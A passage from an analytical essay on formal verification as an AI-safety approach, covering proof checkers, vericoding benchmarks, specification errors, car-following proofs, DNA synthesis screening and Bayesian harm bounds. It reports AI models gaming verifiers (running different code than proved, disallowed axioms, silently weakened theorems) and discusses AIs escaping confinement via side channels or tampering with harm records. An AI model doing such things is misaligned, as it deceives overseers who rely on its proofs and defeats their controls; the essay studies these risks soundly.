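Necula's proofs were about machine instructions, which the processor runs directly, while the Lean proof is about a translation of the Rust source. If the translator mistranslates a Rust operation, the proof is about a different program. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the originals every time, which is good evidence that the translation is accurate, but not a proof. The Lean proof also doesn't cover errors the Rust compiler might introduce when it produces the machine instructions.

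Researchers have used Rocq to verify CompCert, a C compiler. A proof about a C program and the proof about the compiler must agree on what each C instruction means, but according to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, there are dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C. Hardware can also behave in ways that a proof about source code doesn't describe. Omohundro gives the example of memory chips in which certain patterns of access flip bits in neighbouring rows.

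The checker can be very small for a language such as Metamath or Lean. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus instead pass each proof obligation to a large automatic solver and report its result. Nobody can re-check that result with another tool, as Serbanuta and colleagues point out for Verus. Tegmark's 300-line figure therefore doesn't apply to Dafny, the language in which AI models have had the most success.

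An untrusted model may also exploit weaknesses in the rules for accepting a proof. Lean, for instance, lets a programmer attach separate executable code to a definition, so a model could prove one function correct and have the computer run another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) screens for this trick and others in a test of whole software projects. Attempts rejected as cheating accounted for 14 per cent of the requirements that the strongest model tested failed to prove. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when proofs that relied on disallowed axioms were excluded.

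Fixed rules catch much of this, but Ye and colleagues, like Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) in *AxDafny*, also use a language model to look for tricks that the rules miss. That may be sensible in a benchmark, but in a safety system people would again have to trust the judgement of an unverified network, which the arrangement was meant to avoid.

### How often AI models succeed

In September 2025 Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, published the largest test of the ability to write a program and its proof together. They collected 12,504 specifications from verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and had language models translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They deleted any existing programs and proofs. Each model then had five attempts at most tasks, with the verifier's error messages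 after each failure, and a script rejected known ways of cheating. The main results cover more than 2,000 tasks in each language:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, gave the success rates as 82, 44 and 27 per cent without mentioning that they combine the results of nine models. He also said that success at a simpler task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 68 per cent was one model's score, while the 96 per cent again combined the results of several models. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

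Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low rate in Lean mostly to training, since models have seen far more mathematical proofs in Lean than proofs about programs. Dafny's solver also fills in many steps that a Lean user has to write out. The tasks also differed between languages, so *AlgoVeri* poses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny, which suggests that even Dafny is difficult for models when the algorithms are harder.

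Newer models alone made little difference on the Lean tasks. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* reported that GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of 423 of them with its extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5's rates from 2025 work out at about 22 per cent for the same tasks. Results improved much more when researchers let a model work as an agent, which runs the verifier, reads the errors and revises its proof. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues tested this on 250 competition problems in Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6 per cent in a single attempt, and their agent solved 56.4 per cent in up to 20 attempts. In March 2026, *WybeCoder* reported that better methods had raised the success rate on Verina, a set of Lean problems, from 15 to 55 per cent.

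Progress has been fastest on the VeriContest benchmark. When it came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95 per cent of the programs correct at its first attempt. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues derived from its problems, in about 35 hours and for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. A second run, which tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first and used Opus for the theorems Luna failed to prove, had a recorded cost of $643.

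Much of the difference between the May and October results comes from the test conditions. GPT-5.5 had one attempt without feedback, while Opus 5.5 had up to 40 submissions and could run Lean freely between them. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus, in the benchmark's original Verus format, the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus proofs had been public for months, so the model may have memorized some of them, but no Lean versions existed. Asymptotic sells the verifier it was testing, though anyone with the files can check the Lean proofs.

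Whole software projects are harder to verify. For the Vero benchmark, Ye and colleagues converted 43 projects into Lean and gave agents 90 minutes for each. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the individual requirements but completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any model they tried. The remaining requirements tended to depend on the same few invariants, which a model had to find before it could prove any of those requirements. A nearly complete proof can be worth much less than a complete one, because an attacker needs only one unproved requirement to be false. These tests predate the October results, and nobody has yet reported how Opus 5.5 performs on the same projects.

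### Larger proofs

The vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, so a compiler is a better test of whether AI can prove things about software that people use. In February 2026, one of the developers of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that a translation step in the compiler is correct. The model wrote 7,800 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand, but the model had that proof to imitate, and the developer suggested arguments when it got stuck.

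The same essay mentions two larger efforts. In under a month, Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof about the part of the Move language's compiler that controls how programs share data. Within weeks, a Microsoft group proved about 50 textbook algorithms correct in the language F*, using more than 100,000 lines of proof. CompCert, for comparison, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. Line counts probably overstate what the models achieved, because a model can easily write a long-winded proof, but the saving in time is hard to dispute.

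The CertiRocq developer also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Lean or Rocq will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### How specifications go wrong

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a specification that is too weak. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore meets the specification.

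They also rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny code, which is then converted into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for one set of exercises. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no claim about their output, so Dafny had proved little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. Only 1.9 per cent referred to a definition in a separate specification, though this figure exaggerates the problem because a claim can be meaningful without such a reference. The instructions also contributed to the problem, because their example contained no claim about the output.

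Vempaty and colleagues' system accepts only programs that refer to the separate specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of the accepted programs on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another failed hidden tests. A faulty specification is the most likely explanation, though the test results cannot confirm this in each case.

Translation introduces more errors. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each combination of language and problem source. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations. Some of the successes counted in the 82, 44 and 27 per cent are therefore valid proofs of the wrong specification.

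Specifications that people write can be worse. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents examine CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short Lean problems with human-written specifications. They found errors in 80 problems, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. Automated tests in earlier work had flagged only 18. In 13 further problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, but the benchmark accepted only one.

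Such errors can also distort CLEVER's scoring. A model has to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the official one, so it fails if its specification is correct but the official one is wrong. It can also pass with a useless specification if no program could satisfy either that one or the official one. Two such specifications are logically equivalent, even if one is about sorting and the other about prime numbers.

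AI models are worse at writing specifications than programs. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the English description at its first attempt for 92 per cent of the problems, but an adequate specification for only 48 per cent. The benchmark grades a specification mainly by testing whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Such tests are useful but depend on somebody thinking of the relevant wrong output. In the October run, Serbanuta and colleagues restated the 1,007 specifications for their own verifier but could fully test only 658 of them. They reviewed a sample of 20 from each of two groups of untested specifications, 178 in all, and found no errors, but most of the 178 were neither fully tested nor reviewed.

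A specification may also leave out something that everyone takes for granted. The agent that Breen and colleagues built proved programs correct for 75 of 100 easy problems, but only 32 of these programs passed the original tests. The others all ran out of time or memory, because the specifications didn't mention either, but none gave a wrong answer. The slow conversion from Dafny to Python was partly responsible, but the agent also had an incentive to choose a slow method that was easy to prove.

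Ye and colleagues let agents report a suspect specification by proving that no program could satisfy it, or that several requirements contradict each other. This method revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. But it cannot detect a requirement that is consistent but wrong, such as the one that accepts 0 as the largest number in a list.

A person still has to read the specification. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that even so, this saves a lot of work, because a person can check a short statement and leave hundreds of pages of proof to the machine. He adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Results from CLEVER suggest that even short statements need more careful reading than experts usually give them.

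### Would requiring proofs be too expensive?

In the discussion of the 2024 project list, Omohundro proposed that an AI that cannot prove that its program or plan meets the safety requirements "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another participant replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. A company that skipped the proofs could offer more capable products sooner.

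Omohundro didn't answer this remark directly, but he responded to related ones. He expects AI systems to do most of the work, so programmers will only have to ask for proofs, not learn to write them. He also repeated the argument from his paper with Tegmark that powerful AI will exploit systems built without proofs. If he is right, an unverified product would be cheaper only until somebody attacked it. He conceded that human responses are "the great unknown" and suspects large changes will come only after AI has caused disasters.

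Proofs have since become cheaper, which strengthens Omohundro's case. Proving a theorem about a short program now costs a dollar or two, which a company can easily afford. Proofs can also make software faster, because a program with a safety proof needs no safety checks while it runs. Necula's network filters ran faster than similar filters built with other techniques. But a developer may have to give up efficient methods that are hard to verify. In several Vero projects, agents replaced the original algorithm with a simpler, slower one so that they could finish the proof.

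His argument about attacks is a weaker answer to the objection. The company that skips the proofs may not be the one that suffers the attack, and it may have won the market by then. Buyers would need some way to hold it accountable, such as liability or regulation. Cheaper proofs also don't help with tasks for which nobody can write a specification. For those tasks, the rule amounts to a ban on AI, which a less careful competitor would ignore.

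### Which tasks have a checkable specification?

Some tasks come with a definition of success that is independent of the program. A sorted list must contain the original items in order, and decrypting an encrypted message must return the original message. An existing program can also serve as the specification for a faster version or a translation into another language, as long as people want the old behaviour. This makes a compiler a good subject for proof, despite its size. Necula's memory policy is useful because people can write it once and apply it to every program, whatever the program is for.

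Most business software has only a partial specification. Ye and colleagues explain their format with a small bank ledger, in which a new account must have a balance of zero. A program that also emptied every other account would satisfy this requirement. The engineer has to add that other balances stay the same, then that transfers never create money, and so on, and has no sure way to know when the list is complete.

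Nobody has a specification for many of the tasks that worry people about AI. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds challenged proponents to write one for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate work by researchers such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Another participant, who had worked in cryptography, recalled that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. Omohundro's reply to this participant gave a reason to want a specification but didn't show how to write one. He said that defences against AI attacks will need rules in any case, and that attackers will probably exploit rules that are not formal and proven.

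Miranda is more hopeful and sees no reason in principle why mathematics could not express feelings, values and relationships, including love. Even if he is right, a specification is useful only if the people who rely on it can tell whether it expresses what they meant, and a formula for love would be much harder to judge than one for sorting.

Tegmark's plan to have networks write what they have learned as code, then verify and deploy that code instead of the networks, might solve part of the problem. In his 2025 talk he conjectured that more intelligent networks can write out more of their knowledge this way. He compares it to asking a scientist who has worked out how to fly a rocket to write the program instead of steering. The comparison works for rockets because engineers can already specify where the rocket should go. A network that has learned to judge which experiments are dangerous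 might also write its method as code, but someone would still have to define what counts as dangerous before anyone could prove the code correct. Even with a clear requirement, such as that no experiment may start an outbreak, the proof would need a model of how organisms behave once they leave the laboratory.

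## Can a proof about a model cover the physical world?

Organisms that have escaped from a laboratory are an extreme case. Two cars in a single lane are a much simpler physical problem, and engineers have a proved rule for how far apart to keep them.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed the rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the difficulty of testing. They assume the public will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours. By their estimate, showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

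They don't promise that a car will have no accidents, because a car with others on every side can't prevent them from hitting it. They promise that it will never cause one. To keep that promise, a car must leave enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula and notes that assuming the worst case removes the need to guess what other drivers intend:

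*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to react, and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

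Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The reaction time is 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 metres before it reacts and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The initial gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. In this worst case the rear car is never slower than the front car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped, and comparing their final positions is enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports machine-checked proofs of this rule and of a similar one for cars driving towards each other.

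If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 80.7 metres to stop instead of 60.5, so the safe gap rises to about 76.7 metres. If it keeps the proved distance of 56.5 metres and the worst case happens, it hits the stationary front car at 11 m/s, about 40 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it only rules out a collision if the rear car can brake at 4 m/s².

The front car can also break an assumption. If it runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term of the formula disappears and the rear car needs 81.5 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, calls one restriction on the scenario "no comet".

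An engineer could assume weaker braking from the start. Setting *b* to 2 m/s², for a slippery road, increases the gap to 117 metres, and other drivers would soon pull into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic, and they leave the values to discussion with regulators. They treat sensing errors separately, using statistics. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can validate a rate of one fatality in a billion hours if independent sensing systems check each other.

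### Proofs about symbols

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, turns the tyre problem into a general objection. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a precise symbolic description of the physical world. Carmakers have spent heavily on formal methods and still sell no car with a guarantee that it won't crash. Engineers verified the onboard computing of the Perseverance Mars lander, but not the landing. Dickson expects, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

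Omohundro replied in the post's comments with the example of bridges. Engineers design them from equations and tables of material properties, and they know where these models stop being valid. Many bridges have stood for centuries, so the models are hardly rough or short-lived. A proof could show that a new design follows the engineers' rules.

Another participant objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack possible under a threat model, which is a stated set of abilities the attacker is assumed to have. His bridge example is a good answer to the objection that engineering models are rough, but the in-principle need for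 proofs came from the threat of an adversary. Bridge engineers have no experience with an adversary that searches their rules for gaps.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. The tank's model, for instance, assumed a limit on the inflow without predicting it. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. The following-distance rule uses one, since it allows for the front car braking at any rate up to 8 m/s². Worn tyres make that model unsound. Assuming weaker brakes on the rear car would make it sound again, but would require a longer gap.

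A series of short guarantees can also cover a long period. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier needs to show only that the simpler controller could still recover after the next step or two. For example, an unverified neural network could drive a car as long as the gap ahead exceeded the safe distance, with emergency braking ready to take over. Renewing the guarantee at every step extends it to the whole journey if the assumptions stay true.

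Ammann relies on the kind of monitoring that the 2024 proposal recommends to check whether the assumptions hold. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if its supporters really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do, and monitoring can detect when they fail. However, the warning may come too late to help. For example, worn tyres may show only when the car brakes hard.

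A model can also be accurate for one controller but not for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point about driving simulators. A simulator might predict one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly. But a new program may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator won't include their reaction because nobody has seen it before. The problem is worse for an AI that searches for new plans, because it will often propose actions unlike any in the data used to build the model.

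### What a DNA synthesiser could refuse

Dickson's second limitation is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. The main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would take a physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated a single minimal cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

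How much biology a proof needs depends on what the machine has to guarantee. If it only had to refuse orders for known pathogens on a list, the proof would concern a short program that compares each order with the list. That proof could cover every possible order without any model of a virus or a body, but the machine would still accept a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had an approved list in mind. A biosafety board would sign the sequences it considers safe, and the machine would reject all others. This would also stop unknown pathogens, but a researcher with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for the board. The proof still contains no biology, because the board judges which sequences are safe and may get it wrong.

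Dickson's criticism concerns a different task, proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. One commenter complained that Dickson had replaced the actual proposals with a broader one, and quoted a passage about synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". The complaint is only partly right. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper contains that passage, but it also describes design software that would make only what is "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues likewise propose to keep the risk of harmful applications below a conservative bound for any given sequence. Dickson was therefore criticising claims that the proponents had made, though Omohundro's later version is narrower and so easier to defend.

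Even the approved list depends on some assumptions about the world. One is that nobody can forge the board's signature. Omohundro notes elsewhere that cryptographers cannot prove this and rely on the belief that certain calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. Another is that nobody can open the machine and bypass the check, so it needs tamper-resistant hardware. Engineers would therefore have to model the machine and the ways of breaking into it, which is a far smaller job than modelling a human body.

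Ammann proposes something in between. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect somebody. A verifier could pair each protein encoded by the virus's genes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two can let the virus in. The model would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The verifier would err towards caution, rejecting some useful gene therapies.

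Ammann concedes that this is too hard at present. The guarantee would also cover less than it seems to. Dickson mentions DNA that does harm when somebody inserts it directly into a cell, and a plant virus could destroy a harvest without infecting anyone. The model would have to include every interaction by which real proteins can open a cell. If it missed one, it would be unsound, like the formula that assumed good tyres.

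People are harder to model than cells. Dickson asks how a developer could prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone when the developer cannot know who will repeat it or in what context. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on individual choices, and recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on powerful AI when asked why it matters. Ammann's best answer is that secure infrastructure would leave a rogue AI or a terrorist less to attack, which is a benefit even if nobody can verify a chatbot.

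Ammann also suggests a way to limit an AI clever enough to manipulate its users. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, and the AI has to prove that the solution is unique, it can only give that solution or decline. Its choice conveys at most one bit of information, too little to hide a message in. A commenter pointed out that the AI might convey more through the time it takes to answer. This is a side channel, a physical or timing effect outside the model. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work consists of problems with a provably unique solution. The share can't be large, because there are many good ways to write a program or design a bridge.

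### Missing measurements

A model needs exact data about the starting point to predict exactly what will happen. Dickson illustrates how hard it is to collect such data with a brain-mapping project at Google. By 2024, after several years of work, the scientists had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. A proof about what a virus does to somebody's body would need data of this kind for the whole body.

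Ammann replies that a bound needs much less data than an exact prediction. The following-distance rule uses two speeds and a gap, and needs no data about the engines. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If *m* is its mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *x* its distance from the centre and *v* its speed, then the energy ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² stays constant, so a weight with energy *E* can never be further from the centre than √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, the limit is 10 centimetres. This limit holds for all time, and nobody has to know where the weight started or simulate its movement to calculate it.

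One participant thought it very unlikely that anyone would find such a neat simplification for a large neural network or a brain. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to predict, but proposed limiting what they can do and proving that they stay within those limits. Engineers can choose machine designs that are easy to bound, so the lack of data is a weak objection to proofs about machines, though a serious one to proofs about bodies and minds. Proofs about machines still depend on somebody measuring the energy in the spring and making sure that nobody pushes the weight.

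### Will AI help in time?

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at proving theorems, but expected models and specifications to remain the bottleneck. Human experts had already spent millions of hours modeling physics and biology without coming close to what a proof would need. Dickson defined AGI as AI as capable as a human expert, and argued that adding more experts of that ability might not change much. Dickson thought substantial help would have to come from superintelligence, which would arrive too late.

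The premise about theorem proving has held, and Dickson probably underestimated how fast it would come true, since proofs about short programs now take so few resources to produce. The premise that models of the world are the harder part also stands, because the proofs of 2025 and 2026 described so far concern programs and mathematics, and none required a new model of a physical process. GPT-5.5 has also been worse at writing specifications than at writing programs, which suggests the same thing, though a specification for sorting is very different from a model of a virus.

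The premise that AI would first match experts and only later surpass them has held up less well. AI models already write some long proofs much faster than experts do, but are much less reliable at other parts of the same work. AI is therefore already giving substantial help with proofs before reaching superintelligence, and its help with modelling could also come unevenly. The argument about hours of work is also weaker than it looks, because a thousand times more expert labour would make a great difference wherever labour is scarce, though not where a laboratory has to wait for cells to grow.

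Ammann expects AI to help draft formal models and to look for surprising consequences that reveal mistakes in them. Experts would still have to read and approve each model, because an AI working alone could introduce errors or deliberately mislead them. As evidence of progress, Ammann cites a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in a year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, but this shows progress on proofs, which Dickson already expected. Ammann's example of WorldCoder is more relevant because it writes programs that model its surroundings, but those surroundings are simple artificial environments without physical complications such as tyre wear.

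### Matching the proof to the machine

A buyer can check a proof certificate on a laptop, but this does not show that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. A manufacturing fault or a hidden backdoor may make its circuits differ from the diagram. Dickson points out that a thorough inspection might mean taking the machine apart, and that somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. In Dickson's view, such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection, and AI companies are unlikely to agree to that.

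Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system and tamper-resistant hardware to protect the keys, but accepts that people also need reasons to trust the hardware. A signature proves only that someone with the right key vouched for the machine, so it is still valid if the factory made the chip incorrectly.

Omohundro wants verifiable records of how every component was made and maintained. His example is the container ship that lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024, killing six people. One of his questions is why the backup generator did not power the propulsion system. Another participant replied that circuit diagrams leave out the possibility that a power source fails. Even a well-designed ship can become unsafe when managers cut features, builders make mistakes or crews ignore manuals. Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent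 every physical failure, but said that engineers can bound how often failures happen and limit the damage. He expects that robots will eventually do much of the work and that formal rules will govern each stage.

Such records would help investigators and insurers, but depend on the sensors and people that produce them. Dickson is right that inspection remains necessary, but it need not always be continuous. Many countries, for example, require regular tyre tread checks, which are a cheap way to keep the assumption about braking valid.

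### Is known physics a sufficient foundation?

Omohundro would ultimately base safety proofs on the laws of physics. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday life. Carroll's "Core Theory" combines quantum field theory with gravity where gravity is weak. It applies at particle energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from objects like black holes. Physicists may find a deeper theory, but it would have to give the same predictions within these limits. If Carroll is right, an AI could exploit a gap in the known laws only by creating conditions outside these limits, which would take equipment on the scale of a particle accelerator.

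One of his critics replied that nobody can calculate what the theory predicts for most everyday things, such as turbulence or the behaviour of manufactured materials, so nobody would know if it were wrong about them. Newton's theory of gravity also seemed to fit the planets, apart from small errors that looked random until relativity showed they were systematic.

A participant with experience of molecular simulation disagreed. A new effect that changed the behaviour of ordinary matter would almost certainly show up in precise measurements of atoms, and simulations that start from basic physics reproduce the properties of real materials. Researchers could in principle have produced this agreement by adjusting their methods, but then they would also have corrected their values for the band gap, a property that determines how semiconductors conduct. For decades the standard method gave values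 that were too small, and everybody in the field knew it.

Omohundro has the better case about the laws themselves. He adds that a 4 per cent disagreement over the radius of the proton led to hundreds of papers, so physicists would be unlikely to overlook a larger anomaly within the theory's limits. But as another participant noted, Dickson's limitations still apply even if Carroll is right. Engineers do not calculate with the Core Theory. Deriving a minimum braking rate of 4 m/s² from it would require calculating the friction between a particular rubber and a particular road in the rain, which in practice engineers measure.

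Omohundro describes engineering as a stack of models, each justified by the one below. In chip design, for example, a digital model rests on a model of the physical layout, which rests on one of electricity and materials. He admits that physicists cannot yet formally justify two steps near the bottom: from the equations of quantum theory to the statistics of measurements, and from the motion of particles to the statistical laws of heat and pressure. He would add both as axioms, with strong experimental support, and watch for an adversary able to violate them. A proof "down to physics" would therefore still rest on unproved assumptions.

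The steps higher up are more likely to fail. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory chips, works because the digital model leaves out an electrical effect that the layer below would have shown. The attack breaks no law of physics. Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. The debate about unknown laws therefore matters less to the 2024 proposal than the missing links between known laws.

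### When nobody knows which model is right

Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had described the 2024 proposal unfairly, since it asks for a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that for the worst threats only a bound very close to zero would be interesting. That is true when attackers can try repeatedly. If a DNA synthesiser makes a pathogen in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. Dickson also suspected that modelling a system well enough for 50 per cent confidence takes nearly as much work as modelling it for 100 per cent. That may be true of viruses, but engineers often reduce a machine's failure rate by adding a wider safety margin or a second sensor, without modelling the machine in more detail.

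A bound on the probability of harm still depends on the model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to find a bound that holds even though nobody knows which model is true. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories that fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the true theory. If the members average their predictions, a correct warning from a minority may have little effect on the result, but the highest risk that any member predicts cannot be lower than the true risk.

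Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by Bayes' rule. They multiply each theory's prior probability by the probability the theory assigned to the observed data, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives each theory's posterior probability. The system then multiplies each theory's posterior by the risk of harm that theory predicts, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's risk as its estimate. If the estimate is too high, the system rejects the action.

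Suppose a self-driving car considers three theories about its grip on the road, with these invented figures for the risk of a collision in some manoeuvre:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tyres | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn tyres | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Ice on the road | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average risk is 0.058. The cautious rule picks the worn-tyres theory and estimates 0.5. This is correct if the tyres are worn but too low if the road is icy, in which case the true risk is 0.9. Bengio and colleagues prove that as data accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1, and after some number of observations the estimate is never below the true risk.

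The theorem makes strong assumptions. The system must consider a countable set of theories (one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), which must include the true theory with a prior above zero. The observations must be independent and come from a fixed distribution. The theorem also doesn't establish how many observations are enough, so a driver can't use it to tell whether the system has enough data before the first icy bend.

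The second set of results doesn't require observations to be independent, which they rarely are when a system's own actions affect what it observes. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The system can therefore discard every theory whose posterior is below δ times its own prior and use the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts as its bound. This bound holds only with the probability chosen by setting δ. If the ice theory had a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its cutoff is 0.005. Its posterior of 0.02 is above the cutoff, so the system keeps the theory and the bound is the 0.9 risk it predicts.

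This protection makes the system very cautious. Demanding more certainty means choosing a smaller δ, which keeps a larger number of far-fetched theories under consideration, and any one of them can be enough to block an action. A longer list of theories has the same effect, because the priors must add up to 1 and each theory gets a smaller share. But a short list is more likely to leave out the true theory. If the car has a leaking brake line and no theory includes leaks, the posterior will favour whichever theory best fits the ordinary driving seen so far, even if that theory is badly wrong about emergencies.

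Bengio and colleagues do not require developers to write down what counts as harm, which is an advantage when nobody has a specification. The system still needs a source of data about harm, and they leave its design to future work. They also point out that an agent might interfere with the record so that it shows no harm when harm has occurred. Calculating the posteriors for a realistic set of theories would take enormous computing power, and an approximation may lose the guarantee.

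### Proof as one layer

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the safety problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time studying what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. He regards formal verification as one valuable approach among several, and would like to see a demonstration even if it loses him a bet. The car example partly supports him, since people can identify worn tyres as a risk without a theorem. But with the formula they can also calculate that worn tyres add 20 metres to the safe distance, and they have a short list of the other quantities to check.

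Omohundro agrees that safety has to be assessed for whole systems, because a weakness at one level can spread to the others. For example, someone could hire a fleet of self-driving cars to block the roads for extortion, even if every car kept the correct distance from other cars. He concludes that manufacturers should formally model each level, from the chips to society, and provide certificates for all of them. A specification for society would have to distinguish someone hiring cars for extortion from someone hiring them for a wedding, and Omohundro has not shown how to write such a specification.

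Dougherty draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. A proof can close the implementation gap, but attackers can still use side channels or the world gap, so Dougherty treats the proof as one of several imperfect layers of defence. Like the tank's two sensors, the layers help most when they fail independently. If they all depend on the same false assumption, an attacker who discovers it may get through every time.

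Dougherty would use proofs to secure critical software and to confine an AI so that it can affect the world only through code it has proved correct. A sufficiently superhuman AI could probably still escape through a side channel, but Dougherty is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs well before it reaches that level, so the confinement would be useful for a time. According to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather try to close the world gap than rely fully on layers.

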